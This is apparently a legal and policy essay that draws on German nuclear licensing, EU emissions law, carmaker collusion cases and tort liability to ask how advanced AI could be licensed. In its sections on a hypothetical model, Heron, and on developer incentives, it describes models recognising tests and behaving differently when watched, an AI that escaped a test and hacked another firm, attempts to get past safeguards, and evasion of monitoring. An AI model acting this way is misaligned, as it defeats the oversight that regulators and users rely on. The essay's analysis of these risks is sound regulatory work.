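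Generally recognised rules are the easiest standard to apply, because an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think, but they lag behind new developments. The middle standard, the state of technology (*Stand der Technik*), keeps up better but is harder for officials and judges to establish. The German version of the AI Act uses the same term for "state of the art", although EU courts interpret such terms independently of national law.

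Because the standard refers to science as well as technology, it is not tied to current practice. The court held that an operator must take whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary, even if they are not *technisch gegenwärtig machbar* (technically feasible at present) (p. 136 of the reported decision). *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) explains that the authority must refuse the licence if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible. The plant with the corrosion problem therefore stays unlicensed until someone invents a better valve or the operator finds another way to prevent the harm.

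Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, borrows another scholar's description of this standard as being at the front of scientific progress. The Code similarly defines the state of the art as the forefront of research. But its definition helps determine which existing methods a developer must use, whereas the German clause also covers precautions for which no method exists yet.

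### Dynamic protection of fundamental rights

The court called this open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect life and health. Because the Act refers to science, that protection becomes stricter as soon as knowledge improves, without a new vote in parliament. The judges thought that rigid rules would be a step backwards for safety, and that people had to tolerate some legal uncertainty in return for flexibility. They also said that parliament may have to reconsider a decision if later developments cast doubt on its basis.

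The protection is much less dynamic once a plant is running. According to Winter, courts review a licence against what scientists knew when the authority granted it. If knowledge improves later, the authority can order upgrades, but it must compensate the operator unless the plant poses a "significant danger", which is hard to prove. When an operator changes part of a plant, only the affected parts must meet the newest standard.

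The burden of proof also shifts once a plant is licensed. An applicant must supply the relevant information, and the authority must refuse the licence if that information does not show that the plant meets the safety requirements. For measures against a licensed plant, the authority carries the burden, much as the European Commission does under Article 93 of the AI Act. The strictest part of the German system therefore depends on a requirement to get permission first, which AI developers in the EU do not face.

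### Practical reason and the risk that everyone must bear

In the same decision that made feasibility irrelevant, the judges refused to require absolute safety. They wrote that scientific knowledge only approximates the truth and that new experience can always correct it. In a phrase Marburger quotes, they described it as only the latest state of "unwiderlegten möglichen Irrtums" (unrefuted possible error). A duty to exclude every danger with certainty would require more than people can know, and the state could then hardly authorise any technology.

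The court therefore held that an authority may grant a licence only if, by the state of science and technology, it can practically rule out harm to life, health and property. Uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason" is inescapable, and all citizens have to bear it as a socially acceptable burden.

German lawyers call this burden residual risk. The term is narrower in nuclear law than in machinery law, where it includes the well-known danger of a saw blade. A risk that people can realistically expect to cause harm is not residual in nuclear law, and the operator has to deal with it. The worse an accident's consequences would be, the lower its probability must be.

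The Act contains no figure, but according to Winter, experts commonly understood that a core meltdown combined with a leak in the containment had to be less likely than about one in a million per year of a reactor's operation. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is 200 times higher, at 1 in 5,000 a year. Germany built 32 commercial reactors between 1962 and 1989. If each had run for 40 years with exactly a one-in-a-million risk per year, the chance of at least one meltdown with a containment leak would have been about 1 in 780.

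The one-in-a-million threshold is debatable. Marburger argued that nobody can calculate whether danger begins at one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, because somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

### Danger, precaution and residual risk

Operators do not have to deal with risks below the threshold of practical reason. Above it, lawyers traditionally distinguish between danger and precaution.

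The concept of danger comes from police law, where it means that the authorities know enough to predict probable harm. If engineers know that a certain pipe tends to crack and that a crack would release radioactivity, the operator has to prevent this whatever it costs. Precaution covers cases in which the probability of harm is low or the authorities know too little to call something a danger. The law requires no measures against residual risk.

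Until 1985, courts and authorities mostly read section 7(2) no. 3 as a duty to avert danger in the traditional sense. The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, changed this in a case about a plant planned at Wyhl on the Upper Rhine. *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums* (Roller 2002), a legal opinion for the environment ministry, quotes the ruling, which requires authorities to also consider possible harm when the only reason they cannot rule it out is that current knowledge neither confirms nor refutes a causal link. The judges called this a *Besorgnispotential*, or potential for concern. They also held that authorities cannot rely on engineering experience alone and must consider "merely theoretical" reasoning too.

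Winter reads the Wyhl ruling and a later one as requiring authorities to take account of dissenting scientists as well as the mainstream. On that reading, an operator cannot settle a question by showing that most experts are not worried. Marburger, writing before Wyhl, accepted that an outsider's findings count in principle, but only if they are experimentally tested and secure. Marburger feared that authorities would otherwise rely on theories that were more likely to be wrong. It seems reasonable to apply that caution mainly to theories that a design is safe, since a poorly tested theory of how an accident might happen can still be a good reason to investigate.

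The Wyhl ruling's principles were stricter than its result. A lower court had required a concrete shell around the reactor's pressure vessel in case the vessel burst. After hearing evidence, the appeal court concluded that catastrophic failure was practically excluded, although an expert commission had once recommended such a shell for a reactor near a city. The Federal Administrative Court let the licence stand without the shell. The plant's opponents eventually won only because the state government refused further permits after continuing protests.

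Legal scholars disagree about whether feasibility matters for precaution. Breuer, from whom the Constitutional Court took the idea of practical reason, held that averting danger is compulsory, but that where practical reason gives no cause to expect harm, further precautions are required only if they are technically feasible and proportionate. Bender, by contrast, held that if experts know a chain of events can lead to an accident, it counts as a danger however unlikely it is. In Bender's view, residual risk is acceptable only where experts have used every available source of knowledge and still cannot tell whether the accident is possible.

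Roller favours treating protection against danger and precaution against risk as one duty, because the Wyhl judges wrote that both dangers and risks must be practically excluded. On that reading, an operator cannot avoid the duty by showing that a threat is only possible, or that nobody knows how to remove it.

### How the boundary has moved

Before 1986, German regulators treated a core meltdown with a failed containment as residual risk. After the Chernobyl accident, they accepted that such an accident was more likely than they had assumed. Operators added ways to keep the core from melting even after the normal safety systems had failed. They also prepared to release some radioactivity in a controlled way if pressure threatened to burst the containment.

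Chernobyl did not make Germany's reactors more dangerous, but experts learned something from it about how such accidents happen. Whether operators were required to make the changes that followed remained contested for years. Some officials regarded the changes as a voluntary reduction of residual risk. Roller thought this view was incompatible with the Wyhl judgment, under which authorities must consider accidents beyond those a plant was designed to withstand.

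The legal treatment of deliberate air crashes changed in a similar way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A plaintiff challenged a 40-year licence to store spent fuel next to the Brunsbüttel reactor. In April 2008, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008) set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that authorities may not dismiss this kind of terrorist attack as residual risk. In a separate 2012 case, it confirmed that a targeted air crash calls for precautions.

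The Federal Administrative Court's *Decommissioning and dismantling licence under atomic energy law* (2021) shows that the boundary also depends on what an aircraft would hit. An environmental association had challenged the licence to dismantle Isar 1, a Bavarian reactor that stopped producing power in 2011. The plan included new storage areas for low- and medium-level radioactive material. The authority treated a deliberate crash onto these areas as residual risk. The court agreed, because the material was less hazardous and a terrorist was unlikely to target the storage areas instead of the large reactor building beside them.

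The lower court had gone further and treated a crash onto the whole decommissioned plant as residual risk. The Federal Administrative Court rejected this because the building had still held fuel and an attack on it was not beyond all likelihood, even though closing the reactor had made it a less attractive target. The lower court's mistake did not change the result, because the reactor building still had a valid operating licence that the dismantling licence did not affect.

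### Who decides where practical reason ends

The licensing authority decides where precaution ends and residual risk begins. Judges review this decision only to a limited extent, checking whether the authority investigated the risks sufficiently and whether its assumptions were arbitrary. In a dispute over the Biblis reactor, a court reminded the plaintiffs that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific controversy with their own. The plaintiffs quoted this in a brief that IPPNW, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, published as *Biblis Klagebegruendung*.

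Although their review is limited, courts can cancel a licence if the authority investigated carelessly. When the lower court reheard the Brunsbüttel case in 2013, it cancelled the storage licence because the authority had not properly investigated some attack scenarios, including the crash of a very large airliner. The court did not have to find that such a crash would breach the casks. The fuel still stayed in the store, under an order from the state's nuclear regulator, because there was nowhere else to put it.

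Most lawsuits against German nuclear plants failed, however, and critics have long complained that "practical reason" is too vague to restrain an authority. Roller also cites a criticism that the Constitutional Court used two contradictory standards, practical reason and the limits of human knowledge. For example, a person can know that an accident is possible and still think it unreasonable to spend another billion on preventing it.

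Marburger argued from this tension that any event experts cannot exclude with certainty is possible, and that engineers can improve almost any safety system given unlimited money. A duty limited only by human knowledge would therefore never end. Marburger concluded that practical reason must include a comparison of cost and benefit, at least in the grey area between danger and acceptable risk, with safety taking priority in case of doubt. This reading would bring German nuclear law fairly close to the British test of gross disproportion. It is hard to reconcile with the Constitutional Court's wording, which does not mention cost, but it may describe what authorities did in practice.

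The Constitutional Court defended this vagueness on the grounds that assessing risk depends on too many changing circumstances for parliament to settle in advance, and that the executive was better equipped to keep adjusting safety measures. A fixed figure of one in a million might not have helped much with air crashes, because nobody can calculate how often terrorists will attack.

A more serious weakness was that the strict standard left out waste disposal, one of the hardest problems. The Act did not make the safe disposal of radioactive waste an explicit condition of a licence. Authorities used their discretion to ask for proof of disposal for only six years, and operators could meet this with temporary storage. Reactors were licensed even though there was a clear scientific case for a final repository and the technology for one had not been delivered. Germany still has no final repository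 for spent fuel.

Politicians, rather than judges, stopped the nuclear programme. The Kalkar reactor was completed despite lawsuits, but the state government refused to let it operate. Parliament banned new nuclear power plants in 2002, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

### Whether unverified alignment would bar a licence

Suppose a country copied section 7(2) no. 3 into a licensing law for advanced AI, and a developer applied for a licence for a hypothetical model, Heron. Heron rarely misbehaved in its alignment tests, but it often identified them as likely tests. The authority would have to decide whether the developer must take further precautions against possible misalignment, or whether that possibility is an uncertainty beyond the threshold of practical reason.

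The first argument for refusing the licence comes from the Wyhl judgment. Nobody can currently confirm or refute that a model like Heron would behave differently in use than in testing, which is almost exactly what the judges meant by a "potential for concern". The authority could not dismiss this possibility as theoretical, or on the ground that most of the developer's own experts think it unlikely. The developer has the burden of proof, and tests are weak evidence if the model recognises them as tests.

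Researchers can also name the missing precaution, which is a test that a model cannot recognise or a reliable way to read its intentions from the inside. Under the Kalkar decision (p. 136), an authority may not grant the licence if scientists consider such a method necessary and nobody can build it. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. After that, an authority could hardly treat the escape of a capable model as something that practical reason excludes, just as it could hardly treat a major reactor accident that way after Chernobyl.

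The developer's best answer also comes from Kalkar. The court refused to require absolute certainty that no harm would occur, because the state could then never authorise any technology. A developer can run more tests, but it can never prove that a system with billions of parameters has no hidden tendency. If the authority treats the lack of that proof as a missing precaution, it bans every advanced model by requiring knowledge that people may never have.

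The developer could add that the authority should not confuse a hypothesis with a finding. Heron has behaved well in nearly every test, and Marburger holds that only secure scientific knowledge counts. Bender's distinction might also help the developer. If researchers have used every available method and still cannot tell whether Heron could try to escape control, their ignorance looks like the kind Bender would let society accept.

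That last argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers have already seen models attack outside systems and evade restrictions, so they know the chain of events is possible in models of this kind, but not how likely it is in Heron. Under Bender's approach, a known way for an accident to happen counts as a danger even if it is very improbable, so the developer would be worse off than before.

The objection about absolute certainty is stronger, but it applies only to a demand for proof. The authority could instead ask for enough evidence to rule out a catastrophe for practical purposes. In German law, residual risk begins only after an applicant has met that threshold, so a developer is not excused from meeting it because it doesn't know whether it has. The case for refusal therefore seems better for a model that is capable of causing a catastrophe and free to act on the internet.

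The developer may have another way to get its licence. Reactor operators had to make a meltdown very unlikely and build a containment around the core, and they could count both towards the benchmark. They did not have to show that fuel could never melt. An AI developer could likewise rely on safeguards that would work even if the model were misaligned. After Heron's developer improved its safeguards, one in 1,000 attempts to get past them still succeeded. If every success led to a catastrophe, the developer would meet a benchmark of one in a million a year only if Heron tried less than once in 1,000 years. The developer would do better to limit what a successful attempt could achieve.

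The Isar 1 ruling supports this approach. The same crash counted as residual risk at a store of less hazardous material but not at a building full of fuel. Similarly, an authority could accept unverified alignment in a model that can only summarise documents and reject it in one that can break into computer networks.

For models between these extremes, the courts' limited role would matter a great deal. An authority that licensed Heron would probably win in court if it had examined how test recognition affects the results and explained why the remaining doubt was acceptable. If it had simply adopted the developer's conclusion, it would be in much the same position as the authority that lost the Brunsbüttel case.

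## Industrial and car emissions: why firms may withhold safety improvements

German nuclear law raises the standard when scientists learn something new, regardless of who employs them. EU pollution law raises it based on what the cleanest plants achieve and requires other plants to come close. This puts pressure on laggards, but a firm that finds an improvement may create a new duty for itself. AI developers are in a similar position because they invent many of the alignment tests that the law may later require them to run.

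### How good plants become binding limits

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large installations such as refineries, steelworks and pig farms to apply "best available techniques". Under the consolidated text, a technique is available if it has been developed to a scale that the industry can use under economically and technically viable conditions, and the best techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole. A filter that works only in a laboratory doesn't count, so this standard is closer to the one in machinery law than to the Code's, which is the forefront of research.

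The European Commission collects data from member states, industry and environmental groups to find out what the techniques can achieve, then publishes a reference document for each sector. The binding part, the BAT conclusions, usually gives a range of emission levels for plants that use the techniques. National authorities write a limit into each plant's permit and have four years to update existing permits. US regulators calculate their minimum for toxic pollutants from the best performers, whereas the EU's range comes from discussions among experts.

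Suppose the conclusions for glassworks give a range of 20 to 80 milligrams of a pollutant per cubic metre of exhaust gas. The authority could set a plant's limit anywhere in that range, and authorities often chose the top. A glassworks that could easily have reached 30 then had the same limit as one that struggled to reach 80.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) changed this. Authorities must now set the "strictest achievable" limit for each plant. The operator must analyse whether it can meet the strict end of the range and show the best overall performance it can achieve. If the glassworks can reach 30, its limit should be 30. An authority may set a limit above 80 only if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the range disproportionate to the environmental benefit. It must review that exception at least every four years.

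The best available techniques are not always enough, either. If air or water quality standards require stricter conditions than those techniques can achieve, Article 18 requires the authority to add further measures to the permit. According to a recital, these could include limiting the plant's operation or capacity. The sufficiency argument would fail here much as it did for vinyl chloride, because a plant with no better filter available can still produce less.

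Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the revision into national law, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Before that deadline, the European Commission proposed simplifying parts of the Directive. Its *Environment Omnibus Package* (2026), a set of slides from January, states that governments still had to meet the deadline because nobody could predict the proposal's outcome.

The EU revised the rules partly because lax limits discourage "frontrunners", the firms willing to install more effective techniques. A glassworks that pays for a better filter has to compete with others that don't. But under the new rule, the operator carries out the assessment that determines its own limit, so a manager who discovers that the plant can cut emissions to 30 has a reason not to check whether it could reach 25.

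### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. A standard tends to tighten whenever a firm shows that it can do better, which can discourage firms from revealing what they can do. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the effect in economic planning, where planners almost always base future targets partly on current performance. A factory that beats this year's target earns a bonus but gets a harder target next year, so its manager has to weigh the two and may decide to produce less than the factory could.

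An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it finds a test that reveals hidden misaligned behaviour. Publishing the test brings a one-time benefit of 5, through reputation and easier recruitment. The regulator then treats the test as state of the art, so the developer must run it on each of its next four models, at a cost of 3 per model. The total cost is 12, so publishing leaves the developer 7 worse off.

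That calculation leaves out the rivals, who now have to run the test too. Suppose the test costs them more because their models work differently, and as a result they lose sales worth 4 per model to the discoverer. Over four models, the discoverer gains another 16.

| | Rivals' costs don't matter | Rivals lose sales |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from publishing | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the test on four models | −12 | −12 |
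| Sales won from rivals | 0 | 16 |
| Net result | −7 | 9 |

The developer breaks even if it wins sales worth 1.75 per model. So a mandatory standard can reward or punish invention, depending on who finds the new requirement hardest to meet. It can also reward the wrong invention, because a developer might promote a test mainly because its competitors will struggle with it.

The result also depends on how likely a rival is to find and publish the same test soon. If a rival does, a developer that stayed silent pays the 12 anyway and misses the gain of 5. If its rivals' costs don't affect its sales, publishing is the better choice when that chance is above 7 in 12, or about 58%. Firms that agree with each other to stay silent can bring the chance close to zero, which makes withholding the better choice.

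A developer that would run the test on all its models anyway loses nothing if a rule requires it, so it gains 5. The ratchet discourages firms only from revealing measures they would sometimes prefer to skip. With alignment tests, though, developers may worry less about the expense of running the test than about failing it, since a failure can delay a release by months. Even a conscientious developer might hesitate to tell the regulator about a test that its next model could fail.

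Some experimental evidence suggests that competition weakens the effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied workers whose employers could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labour market, and competition nearly eliminated them, whether the market favoured firms or workers. This is only weak support for the second column of the table, because a worker in a competitive labour market can leave an employer who keeps raising the target, while a developer that wants to sell in the EU has no alternative to the AI Office.

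### The American carmakers and the smog devices

In the 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhausts. In 1955, the American carmakers signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. The agreement also barred each company from announcing a device without the others' consent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

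A 1960 California law later gave carmakers a strong reason not to disclose working exhaust controls. It required the controls on new cars once a state board had certified at least two devices, so a carmaker that developed a working device would have helped to create a duty to install it. In 1964, the board approved four devices from companies outside the car industry, and the requirement took effect for 1966 models.

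In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents for such equipment from others. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes one of the devices, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. The government alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also alleged that their executives lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to have exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that they found a way only because outsiders had built similar devices.

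If that allegation was true, the industry had misrepresented the state of the art to its regulator, and the regulator found out only because someone else had a device to sell. The carmakers denied any wrongdoing, and no court decided the matter. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The companies then negotiated a settlement for eight months. They made clear that they would not settle if they had to admit liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

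The court approved the settlement, a consent decree with no fines, in October 1969. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was more lenient. It still prohibited agreements to delay emission-control devices, but it explicitly allowed lawful joint research and let the companies file joint statements with regulators. It expired after five years.

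States and cities also wanted the carmakers to fit controls to cars they had already sold. In 1973, the court dismissed 34 such cases. It assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay known devices, but held that antitrust law exists to protect competition and could not be used to clean the air. By then the law had ended the agreement, and the plaintiffs themselves said that the carmakers were "competing like crazy".

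### The German carmakers and the AdBlue tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Many diesel cars reduce them by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust. A car that injects more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but the driver has to refill the tank sooner. If a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if using two could clean the exhaust better.

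Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the sizes of these tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information about expected AdBlue consumption. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies, dates this conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. The Commission considered that the conduct could by its nature restrict competition to clean exhausts better than the law required.

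The antitrust commissioner Margrethe Vestager said that the companies had the technology to go beyond the legal standards but had colluded to limit its use, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Commission did not decide whether their cars met those standards. The case was separate from Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal, which involved cars without AdBlue tanks, according to McHugh and Cassert in *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion*.

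In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875,189,000, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies acknowledged their involvement and settled.

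Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It also dropped a second charge, about particle filters for petrol cars, because the evidence was insufficient. The Commission did not have to prove that the agreement had any effect, since it treated the agreement as a restriction of competition by object. This mattered to BMW, which says it made its tanks much larger than the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this in its decision (BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*).

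Both cases show that competitors may agree to limit a safety feature when each would find it inconvenient if a rival did better. The agreements lasted for years. The German one ended in 2014, and the Commission did not inspect the companies until 2017. But neither case proves that firms hide improvements because they fear stricter rules. The American allegations never went to trial. The German companies had an ordinary commercial motive, because a large tank takes up space and adds weight, and EU emission limits were fixed numbers that didn't tighten automatically when one car did better.

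### Whether technology standards slow innovation

In *Reforming Environmental Law*, Ackerman and Stewart (1985) argued that American rules based on the best available technology make firms install established controls but give them little reason to develop better ones, and may even discourage it. They wanted regulators to sell tradable pollution permits instead. A firm that cuts its emissions below what its permits allow can then profit by selling the ones it no longer needs.

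Wagner (2000) defended the existing approach in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*. Regulators can write these standards fairly quickly and enforce them without proving how much harm a particular plant causes, and competitors face the same requirements. The supposedly better alternatives often need information that nobody has. This defence seems especially relevant to alignment, because a regulator can check whether a developer ran a test but cannot measure misalignment in units, as it would need to do to issue permits for it.

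The best evidence on innovation comes from scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations. From the late 1970s, US rules in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, and often to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide. In 1990, Congress introduced tradable permits. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared patents with data from individual plants. He found that inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make them remove more sulphur. Inventions patented in the 1990s did improve removal.

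This fits the ratchet effect reasonably well, although a simpler explanation is that nobody paid for removal above 90%. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) viewed the older rules more favourably, finding that regulation, and even the expectation of it, had stimulated a great deal of invention, more than public research spending had. Much of it came from companies that made scrubbers, which gained customers whenever the rules tightened.

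The two findings are compatible. Strict rules created a market for controls, but inventors worked on whatever the rules rewarded. If the AI Office required a particular alignment test, developers would probably soon find cheaper ways to run it, but they would have less reason to look for a test that a model couldn't recognise as a test.

### Do AI developers hold back alignment methods?

Developers do publish such methods. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour and published the results. OpenAI and Apollo Research described a way of training models to scheme less, and Anthropic publicly released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to probe other models. The companies also publish results that make them look bad, such as the rise in test awareness that Anthropic measured in Mythos 5.2.

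There is less evidence of withholding, and most of it concerns competition rather than regulation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. This left outside researchers without some of the material they needed to study how the model reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers, with a six-month embargo on some work it considered strategic.

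No developer appears to have been caught hiding an alignment test to avoid having to run it. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would not know about a test that was successfully hidden. It took a grand jury to collect the evidence on the smog devices, and a member of the cartel to reveal the agreement on AdBlue. Developers can also have good reasons for secrecy. If a test appears online, the next model may learn about it in training, and publishing how monitoring works may help a misaligned model evade that monitoring.

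The incentive to withhold has also been weak so far. The AI Office could not enforce the duties on systemic risk until August 2026, so for years developers could publish a test with little risk of being required to use it. If the Office begins to treat published methods as the minimum, developers may not keep publishing them. The Code encourages developers to advance the state of the art, but this does not offset the 12 in the example.

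### Clauses that lower the standard when a rival does

A standard that follows industry practice can also fall, and some developers' own frameworks have allowed for this. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

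The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding only a little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Meta's February 2025 framework had a comparable effect without mentioning competitors' safeguards, because it covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which excludes a model whose dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere.

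Suppose three developers each have safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous requests. One releases a new model with safeguards that stop only 90%. The second lowers its own to 95%, which is still more protective than the first. The third can now point to two competitors below 99%. Each step may comply with that developer's framework, but the industry's normal practice has become less safe.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to provide them. But the reasoning fails for misalignment, because each misaligned model is a separate danger. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, adding the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 1% to nearly 2%.

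How far the legal standard would fall depends on the law. In California, a developer must comply with its own framework, and using a loosening clause in that framework counts as compliance. The Code's standard would be harder to lower. A test remains at the forefront of research even if companies stop using it, and the duty to hold back a model with unacceptable risks has no exception for what competitors do. The Code is weakest on mitigations, which may follow the industry's best practice. A developer could argue that best practice had changed, but would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

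EU pollution law has no equivalent problem, because a glassworks does not get a higher limit when its neighbour starts to pollute more.

### Making disclosure worthwhile

The most direct remedy is to pay the discoverer. In the example, a reward of more than 7 would be enough, whether the regulator paid it in cash or by reducing the developer's other costs. The regulator could also delay the requirement. If the test became mandatory only for the last of the four models, publishing would earn the developer 5 and cost it 3. But three models would then go on sale without a test that might have revealed something dangerous.

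The 2024 revision similarly gives plants time to try new techniques. An authority can suspend some of a plant's requirements for up to 30 months while the operator tests an emerging technique, provided that the plant afterwards either stops the trial or at least meets the normal range. It can also give a plant up to six years to reach the levels associated with such a technique. These allowances make sense for a factory that has to rebuild a furnace. An AI developer probably shouldn't be allowed to skip its existing alignment tests while it tries a new one, but it could run both and get assurance that the regulator won't hold the experimental results against it.

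Outside inventors don't have this problem. A university that finds the test gains its 5 and never has to run it on a product. The American smog devices are a good precedent, although the outsiders did not necessarily profit. Time reports that Detroit's carmakers rejected the exhaust systems of two such companies, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and adopted their own. Governments may therefore have to fund outside research. The 2024 revision set up a public centre to collect and assess innovative techniques for industry, and the UK's AI Security Institute has funded outside alignment research since 2025. But outsiders need access to the most capable models, and developers control that access.

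A regulator could also develop and run the tests itself, and the Commission already has the power to do so under the AI Act. It would still benefit from what the companies know. EU pollution law has a procedure for sharing such information. Operators give confidential data to the Commission, national officials may see it after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and others normally receive it only in anonymised form. The Code's systemic-risk group has so few developers that experts could often guess whose model an anonymised result came from.

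### The antitrust dispute of autumn 2026

Developers could reduce the ratchet problem by cooperating. If they all adopted a new test at once, none would lose sales by going first. But the two carmaker cases also concerned agreements between competitors to do something at the same pace.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

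Altman has a point about tests. The 1982 judgment let the American carmakers do joint research on pollution controls, and in its 2021 letter the Commission listed eight kinds of cooperation between the German companies that it saw no reason to take action against. They included discussing quality standards for AdBlue and jointly developing software to control the dose. The companies had also set joint minimum quality requirements for parts, which was acceptable because each remained free to demand more. By analogy, developers could share an alignment test and agree to run at least that test, as long as each remained free to run a harder one.

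Amodei's request makes more sense for a slowdown, because an agreement to delay models reduces what customers can buy, and American courts generally do not accept safety as a defence for restricting competition. The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement, since companies can separately tell the government they would like a slowdown without promising each other anything. US law also gives considerable protection to firms that jointly ask for legislation. In its letter, the Commission took a similar view of the German carmakers' common position on future emission laws, but warned them not to use it to coordinate their market conduct.

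If a waiver were too broad, developers might use private safety talks to agree that a new test was not ready, much as the American carmakers allegedly did with their devices, and the regulator would have no rival's result for comparison. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could permit developers to share tests and results but prohibit agreements to keep a test secret or delay its use.

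## Liability after harm: industry custom and undiscoverable defects

Developers may keep a regulator's standard low by keeping a better test secret, but courts decide separately what developers owe the people their models harm. Courts don't always accept industry practice, or even the limits of current knowledge, as an excuse. The sufficiency argument is about compliance, so a developer could be right about it and still have to pay damages.

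### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. Two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had received a weather report by radio and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The crews of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had brought their own radios, but these weren't working, and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

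Only one company in the industry equipped its tugs with radios. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces most of Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion, which found the tugs in the case unseaworthy (unfit for the voyage). Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that courts have the final say, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

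Hand did not need to go that far, because one company already had radios. He also noted that a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. The ruling therefore helps plaintiffs when an industry ignores an available device, but not when the device has yet to be invented.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the case to AI. They argue that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice rather than common practice, so voluntary safety standards may already have legal force. Suppose one developer checks signals inside its model for evaluation awareness and a rival doesn't. Someone harmed by the rival's model could argue that the rival should have done the same, though the rival might reply that the method is less reliable than the radios in that case.

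A developer isn't negligent for failing to run an alignment test that doesn't exist, but it might be negligent for giving a model open internet access when nobody has verified the model's alignment and restricting access would have been a small burden.

### The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly extends this rule to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out earlier, so the 1985 directive applies to them unless an update changes them substantially. It was never clear whether software counted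 as a product under the 1985 directive.

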